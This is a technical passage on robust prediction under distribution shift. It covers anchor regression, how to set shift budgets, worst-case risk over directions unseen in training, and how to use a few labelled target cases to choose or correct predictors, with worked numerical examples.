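With squared error, a rare but large shift can determine which predictor has the lower average risk. Suppose that in the illness example the test keeps its calibration in most hospitals, but in a share p of them it drifts by ten times the standard deviation of its noise. The ordinary predictor then has an average risk of 1/2 + 25p, while discarding the test gives a risk of 1. The two are equal when p is 2%. At that rate, a benchmark of 16 randomly chosen hospitals has a 72% chance of including none where the test drifts, in which case the ordinary predictor would have the lower risk in all 16.

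## How the expected size of the shift should set the tradeoff

If the test drifts by 10 in more than 2% of hospitals, the ordinary predictor does worse on average than one that discards the test. An analyst who knows how often the test drifts, and roughly how far, can calculate an intermediate weight that does better than both. Much of the disagreement over whether to use partial or full stability is about whether analysts can know this.

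### Average risk and worst-case risk

At a shift of t, the risk in the illness example is (1 − w)² + w²(1 + t²). Suppose t varies between hospitals and is unrelated to the noise. Averaging over hospitals replaces t² with its average, s:

(1 − w)² + w²(1 + s).

The expected risk when squared shifts average s equals the worst-case risk when they are at most s, so the weight 1/(2 + s) minimises both. An analyst who expects squared shifts to average 5 should therefore use the same predictor as one who wants protection against every squared shift up to 5, even though the first may sometimes face much larger shifts.

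The same holds for any linear rule under squared error. Rothenhäusler and colleagues extend their theorem from fixed shifts to random shifts that are independent of the noise. Such shifts affect the risk only through their second moments, the average squares and products of the amounts they add to the variables. The guarantee therefore covers random shifts of any size whose second moments are at most γ times those in training.

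The equivalence extends to targeted anchor regression, which centres the allowed shifts on a forecast. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* proves that the same rule minimises both the expected loss under a shift with the forecast mean and covariance and the worst-case loss over the matching set of shifts. In a simple case, an unrecorded variable A adds its value to both the feature and the outcome, each of which also has noise of variance 1. If A will have mean 2 and variance 1, the best rule has a slope of 1/2 and a constant of 1, with a risk of 1.50. If an analyst knows only that the average square of A is at most 5, the rule with the lowest worst-case risk has a slope of 5/6 and no constant, and that risk is 1.83.

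### A rare, large drift

Suppose the test keeps its calibration in 95% of hospitals, and in the other 5% it is equally likely to read 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The average squared shift is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the weight that minimizes average risk is 1/7.

| Weight on the test | Average risk | Risk without drift | Risk at a drift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (ordinary predictor) | 1.75 | 0.50 | 25.50 |
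| 1/7 (budget of 5) | 0.857 | 0.755 | 2.80 |
| 1/51 | 0.963 | 0.962 | 1.00 |
| 1/102 (budget of 100) | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.99 |
| 0 (test discarded) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A company that runs the predictor in hundreds of hospitals and cares about total squared error should give the test a weight of 1/7. But in hospitals where the test drifts, the risk at that weight is nearly three times as high as it would be without the test. If a hospital could not tolerate errors of that size, minimising average risk is the wrong goal and the weight should be close to zero. It need not be exactly zero, because a weight of 1/51 does as well at a drift of 10 as discarding the test, and about 4% better on average.

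### Where the average square is not enough

The equivalence depends on squared error, which counts a shift of 10 as a hundred times worse than a shift of 1. Classification error has a ceiling. Suppose two equally common classes have test readings that average +2 and −2, with normal noise of variance 1, and a classifier uses the sign of the reading. Without a shift, it errs in 2.3% of cases. If the readings shift by 10 in 5% of hospitals, the error there is 50%, and the average over all hospitals is about 5%. If they shift by 2.24 in every hospital, the error is about 30%. The average squared shift is 5 in both cases, but for this classifier the frequent moderate shifts do far more harm than the rare large ones.

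Nonlinear models can have a similar ceiling. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* notes that ensembles of decision trees predict constant values outside the range of their training data. Once drift moves the test readings past that range, further drift does not change the predictions, so γ does not correspond to a definite size of shift for these models.

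The shift must also be independent of the noise. Suppose instead that the test exaggerates whatever part of the illness exposure does not explain, so that t equals 2N_Y for each patient. The average squared shift is 4, for which the best weight would normally be 1/6, with a risk of 0.83. Here that weight gives a risk of only 0.28, because the drift makes the test more informative. If t equals −2N_Y, the risk is 1.39. When the shift may depend on the patient in any way, the worst-case risk for an average square of s is

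(√((1 − w)² + w²) + w√s)².

For any s of 1 or more, this is smallest at w = 0. A bound on the size of the shift therefore justifies giving the unstable feature some weight only if the shift is not correlated with what the other features leave unexplained. An opponent who sees each case before altering it can violate that condition.

### The cost of misjudging the size

Suppose the analyst designs for a budget of s but the average squared shift turns out to be r. The formula for the risk then gives an excess over the best achievable of

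(s − r)² / ((2 + s)²(2 + r)).

The table uses r = 5, as in the rare-drift example.

| Budget used | Weight on the test | Average risk | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Setting the budget too high adds less risk than setting it too low by the same factor. However high the budget, the excess risk stays below 1/(2 + r), which is the excess from discarding the test. With a budget of zero, the excess is r²/(4(2 + r)), which grows without limit as r increases. An analyst who is unsure should therefore err on the high side, but a rough estimate is good enough. In this example, a twofold error in either direction adds at most about 0.045 to the risk, whatever r is.

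A more general result includes the same two kinds of loss. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst-case loss over every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. This distance, called the radius, is the shift budget. The paper's bound on the excess loss in the target setting includes a term for how far the target lies outside the radius and a penalty for caution. As the radius grows, the first term shrinks and the penalty increases.

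However, the bound is not a reliable guide to the best radius. In the paper's worked example, the two terms add up to the size of the shift or the radius, whichever is larger, so raising the radius never lowers the bound below its value for ordinary training. The robust method also makes the same decision there as ordinary training for any radius below 1.

### Budgets stated as probabilities

Few people can say how large a squared shift a predictor should withstand, but many could say that it should work in 95% of hospitals. For normally distributed data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression can convert that percentage into a shift size. A predictor's mean residual in a randomly chosen hospital is then normal with mean zero, so in 95% of hospitals its square is at most 1.96², or about 3.84, times the average square across hospitals. The variance of the residuals within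 a hospital is the same for every hospital. The anchor regression loss with γ = 3.84 is therefore the 95th percentile of the risk across hospitals.

In general, γ is the corresponding quantile of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. It is 2.71 for 90% of hospitals and 6.63 for 99%. Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) corresponds to 68% of hospitals.

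If the test's calibration is normally distributed across hospitals with variance 1, least squares gives the test a weight of 1/3, and the risk stays below 0.98 in 95% of hospitals. Setting γ = 3.84 reduces the weight to 0.17 and the 95th percentile of risk to 0.83, but raises the average risk from 0.67 to 0.75.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against using this formula to set γ in practice, because the relationship is more complicated when the data are not normal. On their bicycle rental data, the formula gives a γ of 2.71 for the 90th percentile of daily error and 0.004 for the 5th, while the best values are about 2 and 0.35.

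**Quantile risk minimisation.** Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, make the probability itself the parameter. They assume that the training environments and the target setting are random draws from one population of environments. For each candidate predictor, their method does the following:

1. Compute the risk in each training environment.
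2. Smooth these risks into an estimated distribution, which extends beyond the largest one observed.
3. Find the level that the risk stays below with probability α.

It then chooses the predictor that minimizes this level. Setting α = 0.5 targets the typical environment, and α = 1 targets the worst.

The main theorem concerns how well the estimated level matches the true one for all candidate predictors at once. The error in the estimated risk vanishes as the number of cases per environment grows, but the error in the estimated probability vanishes only as the number of environments grows. A million patients from five hospitals therefore cannot establish that a predictor will work in 95% of hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues also prove that as α approaches 1, their method finds a predictor with the same risk in every environment. In linear models, this is the causal predictor if the causal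 predictor's risk is constant across environments and the environments differ enough.

Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on the chain from X1 to Y to X2, with the noise in X2 varying across 1,000 environments. Each quantile of risk was lowest when α was set to match it, and the weight on X2 fell towards zero as α approached 1. On photographs from wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing, setting α to 0.9 lowered the 90th percentile of risk from 2.73 under ordinary training to 1.81, and the average from 1.31 to 0.98. They suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample or harder than the training ones, either of which would favour a cautious predictor. On a dataset of molecules with tens of thousands of environments, setting α to 0.99 cut the largest risk from 16.04 to 7.16 and raised the average only from 0.051 to 0.053.

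A quantile of risk does not measure how bad the remaining environments are, which is a problem when large shifts are rare. Suppose 5% of hospitals have a drift of 10. A predictor that minimises the risk level for 94% of hospitals can leave out those with drift, so it gives the test a weight of 1/2. At 96%, the risk level depends on the hospitals with drift, and the best weight drops to 1/102. A change in the stated probability too small to justify from data therefore moves the choice from the ordinary predictor almost to full invariance.

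The tail average that Londschien uses changes more gradually. Among the worst quarter of hospitals, the average squared shift is 20, so the weight that minimises their average risk is 1/22. The best weight is 1/52 for the worst tenth and 1/102 for the worst twentieth. Londschien proves that, for normally distributed shifts, using a tail average is the same as raising γ. For example, averaging over the worst 5% of environments corresponds to a γ of about 5.6.

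### Setting the budget in practice

The simplest estimate of s is the variance of past shifts between environments. With ten hospitals and normally distributed shifts, a 95% confidence interval for the true variance runs from about half the estimate to 3.3 times it. If the estimate is 1 and the true variance is 3.3, designing for the estimate raises the risk by 0.11 from the best achievable value of 0.81. So ten hospitals can be enough when shifts are fairly regular in size.

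Ten hospitals are not enough when shifts are rare and large. If 5% of hospitals have the drift, a random sample of ten includes none of them 60% of the time. The estimate is then zero, and the analyst deploys the ordinary predictor, with a risk of 1.75. The analyst would need to sample 59 hospitals to bring the chance of missing the drift below 5%.

Eastwood and colleagues accept that real environments are rarely independent draws, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They suggest collecting data with this in mind, for example by choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training on them, and deploying the predictor in all American hospitals. This would give α its intended meaning, although new hospitals could still differ from those sampled.

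An analyst can fit the rule with several values of γ, test each on environments left out of the training data, and keep the best. If there are many hospitals and the score is the average error, the best γ is close to 1, the value for ordinary training. Protecting against larger shifts requires a stricter score. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend fixing a quantile in advance, such as the 90th percentile of error across environments, and choosing the γ that minimises it on held-out environments. By contrast, Kania and Wit's cross-validation suits only arbitrarily strong shifts.

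The choice of penalty can be erratic when there are few environments. In their study of air pollution in Chinese cities, Oberst and colleagues left out each training season in turn and allowed penalties from 0 to 40. Wherever the procedure chose any extra protection, it chose the maximum of 40, and it might have chosen more if allowed. Leaving out familiar hospitals also gives little information about how to protect a predictor in an unusual one.

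A robust method gives an upper bound on the loss, and the analyst can choose the budget by checking how often that bound holds. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does this for a purchasing problem in which each unit of shortage costs 20 times as much as a unit ordered. For each candidate value of the budget, here a radius, the procedure finds the best order and its worst-case cost, then measures the share of validation batches on which the actual cost stays within that bound. If no candidate reaches the target share, the procedure keeps doubling the largest radius until one does.

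In the illness example, a budget of s keeps a hospital's risk at or below 1 − 1/(2 + s) exactly when the hospital's squared shift is at most s. Requiring this bound to hold in 95% of hospitals therefore sets s to the 95th percentile of the squared shifts. This rule is easy to explain to a hospital, but the rare drift can again have no effect on s, because a budget of zero already meets the 95% target.

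If the analyst knows that the test has changed and the patients have not, they can estimate the drift from unlabelled inputs for a batch of new patients. With 100 patients, the standard error of this estimate is 0.14, so after subtracting the estimated drift, the analyst needs only a small allowance for later changes.

Experts know the limits of some shifts. If a laboratory withdraws any instrument that reads more than 2 points off, t² is at most 4 and the best weight is 1/6, however few hospitals are in the training data. γ is a multiple of the training variation, so with a training variance of 0.5, a limit of 4 means a γ of 8. The same γ applies to every other feature that the anchors moved.

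Li and colleagues argue that the radius cannot be set in a principled way from training data alone, so the analyst needs outside information about the shift. If the size is known but the direction is not, their bounds support setting the radius to that size. They find that robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known but the size may be badly underestimated. The analyst chooses an acceptable loss, and the method minimises how fast the loss can rise above that level as the target moves away from the training data.

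One experiment compared the two methods on stocking a network of warehouses when demand was expected to rise by an uncertain amount. When ordering in advance was cheap, robust satisficing had the lower total cost if planners had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive, and eventually reversed when planners had overestimated the rise.

The same idea gives a shift budget for the illness example without a forecast of the drift. Suppose a hospital can accept a risk of 0.625 when nothing shifts, 25% above the minimum of 0.5. The smallest weight on the test that meets this limit is 1/4, which is the best weight for a shift budget of 2. The hospital can then judge whether an average squared drift much above 2 is plausible, which is easier than predicting the drift's size.

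## Shifts in directions the training data never showed

A shift budget limits how far the features may move. The analyst also has to judge which features will move, because protecting a predictor against one shift can leave it more exposed to another.

Suppose the illness example has a second test, which also equals the severity of the illness plus independent noise of variance 1. In training, only the first test's calibration varied between hospitals, with variance 1. Pooled least squares then gives the first test a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.4. Anchor regression with a very large γ lowers the first weight to zero and raises the second to 0.5, because the prediction now relies on the second test alone. If only the second test's calibration shifts at the new hospital, by t, the risk is 0.36 + 0.16t² for least squares and 0.50 + 0.25t² for anchor regression. Anchor regression therefore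 has a higher risk at every t, even though it was designed for robustness.

### What the training environments leave open

In the paper that gives the closed form for bounded feature shifts, Kostin and colleagues also work out what an analyst can achieve when the next shift is in a new direction. They use the same model, in which shifts act only on the features, and take one unshifted training environment as the reference.

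Confounding contributes equally to every environment, so comparing the reference environment with one where a feature shifted isolates that feature's causal coefficient, as in the causal Dantzig. If the feature did not shift in any environment, this method cannot isolate its coefficient.

The same holds for weighted combinations of features, which are called directions. The training data determine the causal coefficients only along seen directions, where the environments differ. Each environment that differs from the reference only in its averages reveals at most one new direction, but changes in variance can reveal more. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* proves that two environments are enough for a unique stable solution if they differ in every direction. If the interventions changed only a few features, there may be infinitely many solutions or none.

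Suppose no training environment shifted a feature X2, which has variance 1 and is unrelated to the other features. In the training data, the outcome rises by 0.5 for each unit of X2. The true effect of X2 may be 0.5 with no confounding, zero with a confounder producing the whole association, or −1 with a confounder that more than offsets it. All these models imply the same averages, variances and covariances in training, so more patients from the same hospitals would not help a method that uses only those quantities distinguish between them.

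### The worst case over every model that fits

Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk as the largest risk over all the models that fit the training data and all the shifts allowed in each. They split the future shift into a part in the seen directions, with strength γ, and a part in the unseen directions, with strength γ'. As in anchor regression, γ can be a multiple of the training variation. The strength γ' is the largest average squared shift in any unseen direction, and the analyst has to state it in the features' own units because the training data provide no scale for it.

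Their Theorem 3.1 gives the worst-case robust risk of any linear predictor as

reference risk + γ × (cost of seen shifts) + γ' × (C + r)².

The error added by seen shifts depends on how far the predictor's coefficients are from the causal ones along the seen directions. In the last term, r is the length of the predictor's coefficient vector along the unseen directions, which measures its reliance on them. C is an assumed limit on the length of the causal vector along the same directions. The term adds r and C because, in the least favourable model, the causal vector along these directions has length C and points opposite to the predictor's.

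With C = 1, the effect of X2 could be anywhere from −1 to 1. A predictor that gives X2 its least-squares weight of 0.5 could be off by as much as 1.5 for each unit of shift, so its worst-case risk grows by 1.5² = 2.25 for each unit of γ'. A predictor that ignores X2 is off by at most 1, so its worst-case risk grows by only 1. Ignoring X2 adds 0.25 to the risk when nothing shifts, so it gives the lower worst-case risk once γ' exceeds 0.2.

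Neither predictor protects against shifts in unseen directions. If X2 affects the outcome, a shift in X2 also shifts the outcome, in an unknown direction. Every method's worst-case risk therefore grows without limit as γ' increases, if C is above zero. Shifts in directions seen in training are different because the causal coefficients along those directions can be learned from the data, and a predictor that uses those coefficients is unaffected by how far the features move. With γ' = 0, the best achievable risk levels off as γ grows, just as it approached 5 in the example with one feature and a hidden confounder.

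The best predictor lies between full use of X2 and none. Its weight w minimises (w − 0.5)² + γ'(1 + w)², which gives

w = (0.5 − γ')/(1 + γ')

until γ' reaches 0.5, and zero from then on. In the original illness example, every finite budget left the test some weight. That example took for granted that the test has no effect on the illness, so C was zero. When C is positive, expanding (C + r)² produces a term proportional to r itself, which works like the lasso penalty and can set a weight to exactly zero. For the general case Kostin and colleagues derive a threshold for γ' above which the best predictor ignores every direction in which an unseen shift may occur. Their threshold is sufficient but not always the lowest possible, and here it comes to 1.

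Anchor regression has no such term. In the X2 example, it keeps the weight at 0.5 for every γ, as least squares does, because γ applies only to directions in which the anchors shifted the data. Both methods' worst-case risks grow by 2.25 per unit of γ'. When the features are correlated, the two rates can differ, as the example with two tests showed, but both generally exceed the rate for a predictor that ignores the unseen directions. Anchor regression is nearly optimal only when the unseen shifts are very small.

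### Simulations and gene data

Kostin and colleagues simulated 15 features and seven training environments, six of which had shifted averages. When the test shifts stayed within those six directions, the error of least squares rose steadily with γ, while the errors of anchor regression and the predictor that minimises the worst-case robust risk levelled off. When they added shifts in two new directions, all three errors rose in proportion to γ', but much more steeply for least squares and anchor regression. They used the least favourable causal coefficients that fitted the training data and gave the worst-case predictor the correct γ', so the results confirm the theory but do not show how often such cases arise.

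Their test on real data used human cells in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time. Each of 28 genes served in turn as the outcome, with the three genes most strongly correlated with it as features. The training data held 10,691 unaltered cells and 20 cells in which one of the three feature genes was suppressed. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had one of the other two feature genes suppressed instead. To vary the strength of the shift, they kept only the test cells closest to the average of the unaltered cells, from the nearest 10% to the nearest 90%.

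With no unseen shifts, anchor regression and DRIG (which also uses changes in variance) had the lowest errors. Once some cells had a different gene suppressed, both did worse than least squares. The worst-case predictor did better than either, and its advantage grew with the share of unseen shifts. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts got stronger.

The theory predicts this change in ranking, and the data did not come from a linear simulation. But anchor regression and DRIG both ran with γ fixed at 50. A milder penalty would have kept them closer to pooled least squares, which corresponds to γ = 1. The experiment shows that strong protection against the wrong shift can be worse than none, but it provides less evidence about moderate protection.

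Another experiment was more favourable to the same two methods. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) reused the gene data on which DRIG was first tested. They varied the number of suppressed genes represented in training and again measured the largest error over 50 environments, each with an unrecorded gene suppressed.

| Suppressed genes in training | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Error-pattern penalty | DRIG with that penalty |
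|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | n/a | n/a | 0.741 | n/a |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

DRIG's error fell by almost a third as the number of training environments rose from one to ten, which would be expected if each new environment adds directions. But anchor regression and DRIG beat least squares even with one training environment. A new cause of shift need not produce a new direction, because suppressing an unrecorded gene may move the recorded genes in combinations that the training data already contain. Yang and colleagues also chose each method's penalty using the test environments, so none was tested with a γ that was too strong.

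The error-pattern penalty uses information that averages, variances and covariances leave out. A causal predictor's error is just the outcome's own noise. If that noise is independent of the prediction, the average squared error is the same whether the prediction is high or low. Yang and colleagues penalise predictors whose squared error varies with the prediction, which requires data from only one environment. The method cannot separate the causal predictor from least squares when all the variables are jointly normal, because the least-squares error is then independent of the prediction too. There is also no rule yet for setting the strength of the penalty from the training data. When the training data included no suppressed genes, the largest strength they tried worked best in every run.

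### Causal diagrams and nonlinear models

An analyst who knows something about the causal structure can bound the worst-case error without assuming that the relationships are linear. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) start from a diagram showing which variables cause which and which mechanisms may differ between environments. They then search all the models consistent with the diagram and the training data for the one in which a given classifier has the highest error. Because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, this worst case is finite without a limit like C.

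In one example, a classifier has errors of about 11% and 6% in two training environments. The target setting shares one mechanism with the first environment and another with the second. The data do not determine the classifier's error there, but the search shows that it is at most about 18%.

Jalaldoust and colleagues repeatedly generate data from the model on which the current classifier does worst, then refit the classifier to minimise its largest error over all the datasets generated so far. On the coloured digits, one round produced data in which colour almost perfectly predicted the label, and the next produced data with the colours reversed. A classifier fitted to both had to ignore colour, and its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible. Ordinary training had a worst-case error of about 95%, and invariant risk minimisation about 65%. Neither method was given the diagram,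 which showed that only the colour mechanism could change. Kostin and colleagues' method needs no diagram, but it requires a linear model and data from several environments.

For images or gene readings, the relevant directions may lie in a few hidden factors. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) trains a neural network to recover such factors and then applies DRIG to them. The paper proves that the resulting predictor has the smallest worst-case risk over bounded shifts, even compared with nonlinear rules. The proof assumes that the network recovers the factors up to a linear transformation and a constant, that the factors and the outcome are linearly related, and that the noise and the shifts follow a certain kind of symmetric distribution, such as the normal.

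The limit on direction remains, because the guarantee covers only shifts bounded by the variation between training environments. This condition may be easier to meet, though, because a few environments can cover three or four factors but not hundreds of features. On gene data, the method generally predicted better under new perturbations than a neural network trained ordinarily or with invariant risk minimisation, particularly at higher values of γ. It was not clear from the data how many factors to use.

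*Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) gives a nonlinear version of ignoring unseen directions. In its model, some hidden factors have an unstable relationship with the outcome, and the data determine those factors only up to an unknown rotation. Using them at all then gives a higher worst-case risk than using the invariant factors alone.

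### Choosing C

Kostin and colleagues leave the choice of C to the analyst, who starts from a limit on the length of the whole causal vector. If that limit is 5 and the part along the seen directions has length 3, the part along the unseen directions has length at most √(25 − 9) = 4. Without a limit, every predictor has infinite worst-case risk if unseen shifts are possible, so the criterion cannot rank the predictors.

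The choice matters a great deal. The table gives the best weight on X2 in the earlier example, where least squares gives it 0.5.

| γ' | C = 0 | C = 0.25 | C = 1 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

A cautious analyst who picks a large C will discard X2 at the slightest sign of an unseen shift. The training data cannot be used to correct that choice, because C concerns shifts that do not appear in them. As with ridge regression, the units also matter. In the gene experiment, C was simply set to 1.

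Discarding X2 is also best only because the limit treats positive and negative effects alike, so even rough knowledge of the effect's sign can make it better to keep X2. Suppose an expert knows that the effect of X2 is between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 is then off by at most 0.5 for each unit of shift, so the risk grows by at most 0.25 per unit of γ', compared with up to 1 if X2 is ignored.

Unlabelled cases from the target setting, if available, show how far the features have moved and in which directions, so the analyst no longer has to guess γ'. They do not reveal the causal coefficients along the new directions, but an experiment can. Kostin and colleagues suggest using their formula to choose the experiment. The analyst finds the causal coefficients that would give the current predictor the largest error, then intervenes on the features in that direction. In the example, a trial that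 shifted X2 would reveal its effect, and C would no longer be needed.

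## What a few labelled cases from the new setting change

In the illness example, unlabelled cases could not show whether a 2-point rise in X2 − X1 came from a drifting test or from sicker patients. Ten diagnosed patients are enough to tell, because their average Y − X1 is close to 0 if the test has drifted and close to 2 if the patients are sicker, with a standard error of 0.32.

Labels also change the goal. Anchor regression protects against a set of possible settings because nobody knows which one will occur, but once labelled cases arrive, the analyst needs to do well in only one. In the 2026 paper that describes the skin cancer predictor, Kostin and colleagues point out that protection against the other settings may now reduce accuracy. The analyst also has to compare any method with two simple alternatives, the ordinary predictor from the old data and a new predictor trained only on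 the labelled target cases.

### A list of candidates

The skin cancer predictor uses two causes and two symptoms. Its developers know that one symptom looks different in the new population, but they don't know whether the other does too. If the second symptom stays the same, the best invariant predictor uses it and the causes. If it changes, an invariant predictor can use only the causes. And if both symptoms change only slightly, the predictor with all four features may beat the other two. The developers can't tell from the old population which case holds, so Kostin and colleagues train all three candidates on the old data, where cases are plentiful, and choose among them with a few labelled patients from the new population.

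The list of feature sets gets longer as the analyst knows less. If the analyst knows the causal diagram and which mechanisms shift, and there are no hidden confounders, the list contains only the stable blanket and the full feature set. With hidden confounders, there can be 2^(d/4) invariant sets for d features, or over a million when d is 80, even if the analyst has complete knowledge.

An analyst without a causal diagram can test subsets of features for stability across the training environments, as in invariant causal prediction, but keep every subset that passes instead of only the features common to all of them. In one example, only one of two causes shifts between the training environments. Invariant causal prediction returns that cause alone, and a predictor built on it has unlimited risk if the other cause shifts later. The full list of passing subsets still includes the best invariant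 set.

Candidate predictors can differ in the roles they assign to features, as well as in which features they use. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, give an example in which every variable is a digit from 0 to 9. The outcome is X1 − X2 plus noise in the old data and X3 − X2 plus noise in the target setting, wrapping around at 10 in both. The subtraction rule carries over, but X3 replaces X1. They train up to 98 predictors that cover the possible assignments of features to roles, with and without the old data, and keep the one that does best on held-out target cases. With K training environments, M features and n target cases, this adds a risk of order √(K·M·log M/n) compared with knowing the right assignment in advance.

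### How large the gaps must be

Suppose two candidates have risks of 0.50 and 0.51 in the target setting. One way to choose between them is to measure both errors on the labelled cases and take the lower, as in cross-validation. With n cases, measured errors fluctuate in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting a gap of Δ can take about 1/Δ² cases, or 10,000 here. Kostin and colleagues prove that about log(m)/Δ cases can be enough to choose among m candidates, which is on the order of 100 here.

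They avoid the larger requirement by comparing each candidate with a weighted average of the candidates, instead of ranking them by their measured errors. For squared error, the average of two predictors f and g has a risk of

(risk of f + risk of g)/2 − (average of (f − g)²)/4.

If f and g are nearly tied but make very different predictions, their average beats both, and the analyst doesn't need to know which is better. If they make similar predictions, the difference between their errors fluctuates less, so a smaller sample can rank them. The procedure works as follows:

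1. Split the labelled target cases in half. Fit least squares with all features to the first half, and reject every candidate whose predictions differ from this fit by more than its likely estimation error, which is proportional to d/n. If no candidate remains, use the least-squares rule.
2. On the second half, compute a weighted average of the remaining candidates, such as one that gives more weight to those with lower errors.
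3. Reject the candidates whose predictions have an average squared distance from this average of more than about log(m)/n, where m is the number remaining. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more drop out, then use the average. If a round would reject every candidate, use the one closest to the average.

When every candidate is bad, step 1 ensures that the result is at worst a constant factor less accurate than training on the target cases alone. The later steps can match the best candidate once the gaps exceed about log(m)/n. This guarantee assumes that old data is abundant and that the best candidate is close to the best linear rule for the target setting, or at least much closer to it than the other candidates are.

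In favourable cases, selecting from the list needs far fewer labelled cases than least squares. Least squares needs about d/ε to come within ε of the best achievable risk. If the list contains a candidate that good and the gaps are wide, selection needs a number roughly proportional to d, however small ε is, because the precision comes from the old data. With 50 features and an ε of 0.01, least squares needs about 5,000 labelled cases, while selection needs some multiple of 50 that depends on how strongly the features are correlated.

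No other method can reliably pick the better candidate with far fewer than 1/Δ labelled cases. Kostin and colleagues construct two target settings in which the candidates swap ranks but small samples look almost the same. With a gap of 0.01 and six labelled cases, any selection rule picks the worse candidate at least 44% of the time in one of the two settings. A similar result holds for methods that may combine the candidates or ignore them. The proofs are for two candidates, and it is not known whether longer lists require the factor log(m). When two candidates are this close, though, the wrong choice is only 0.01 worse than the right one.

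### Large shifts make the choice easier

The gaps depend mostly on the size of the shift. In the earlier example with two causes and two effects, using all four features has a risk of 1/3 + t²/9. This reaches 1/2, the risk of using only the causes and the stable effect, when t is √(3/2), or about 1.22 times the standard deviation of the noise. The last column of the table shows roughly how the number of labels needed varies, ignoring constants.

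| Shift t | Risk, all features | Risk, causes and stable effect | Gap | 1/gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | n/a |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The all-feature predictor has lower risk below the threshold, while above it the invariant candidate does, by a margin that grows with t². Kostin and colleagues prove that in linear models without hidden confounders, when shifts add to the features, the risk of the invariant candidates stays fixed and that of the others grows with t², except for coincidental values of the coefficients.

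The simulation of this example used three lists of candidates. One had two candidates and reflected full causal knowledge, another had the eight subsets that contain one known cause, and the last had all 16 subsets. At small and large shifts, the three lists led to nearly the same risk. At medium shifts with four labelled cases, the procedure did worse than the stable predictor, and it did worst with the longer lists. With eight labelled cases, the difference shrank. Causal knowledge therefore helped most at medium shifts, where a few labels could not rule out the bad candidates. At large shifts, the labels could rule them out without causal knowledge, provided that an invariant candidate was on the list.

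The stable predictor's advantage over training from scratch can also disappear quickly as labelled cases accumulate. If the variables in this example were normally distributed, least squares trained only on target cases would beat the stable predictor from about 16 labelled cases, whatever the shift. With 100 features and the same risks, it would need about 300. Similarly, in research on intensive care, the best choice moves from the old model to an adjusted one and then to one trained only on local patients.

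### Experiments with real data

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on a light tunnel like the one Kühne and colleagues used. They trained on three environments with 10,000 cases each and predicted a sensor reading after an intervention that caused a strong shift. The candidates were the feature sets that had passed a stability test across the training environments. Over 50 runs, pooled least squares had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. The procedure had a low error with few labels and outperformed plain selection as the number of labels grew.

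Another experiment predicted the brightness of the light source from photographs taken inside the tunnel. A fixed pretrained network turned each image into 512 numbers, and the 21 candidates were linear rules that differed in training environments and method. Ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO on all three environments gave very similar rules with high errors. As labels accumulated, only the new procedure went from matching the accuracy of the best candidate to matching that of a rule trained on target images. Plain selection sometimes did worse than training on the target images alone, even though a rule trained on them was among its options.

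The results support the theory, but they cover only a few target settings, and the average for the photographs comes from just five runs. The procedure also needs two constants that set how readily it rejects candidates. Kostin and colleagues based both on an estimate of the noise, which worked best in practice but doesn't guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold.

Real data may provide no causal knowledge. In an experiment on gene activity with 5 to 60 labelled target cells, no feature set passed the stability test, so the list had to include all 512 subsets of nine genes.

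### Correcting a predictor instead of choosing one

In the example with two causes and two effects, the analyst can use the labelled patients to correct the all-feature predictor instead of only choosing between candidates. The shift changes that predictor's error by the same amount, −t/3, for every patient. Subtracting the average error over n labelled patients gives a risk of 1/3 + 1/(3n) at any t. With four labelled patients the risk is 0.42, below the stable predictor's 0.50.

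Four labels are enough here because only one number has changed. *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) proves a more general result for linear models in which the outcome causes the features. Old data and unlabelled target data can identify what the settings share. The number of labels needed then depends on the number of dimensions in which the mechanisms changed, not on the number of features. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of change occurred can fit a correction for each kind and choose among them with a small labelled validation set. The error added by having to choose grows only with the logarithm of the number of corrections.

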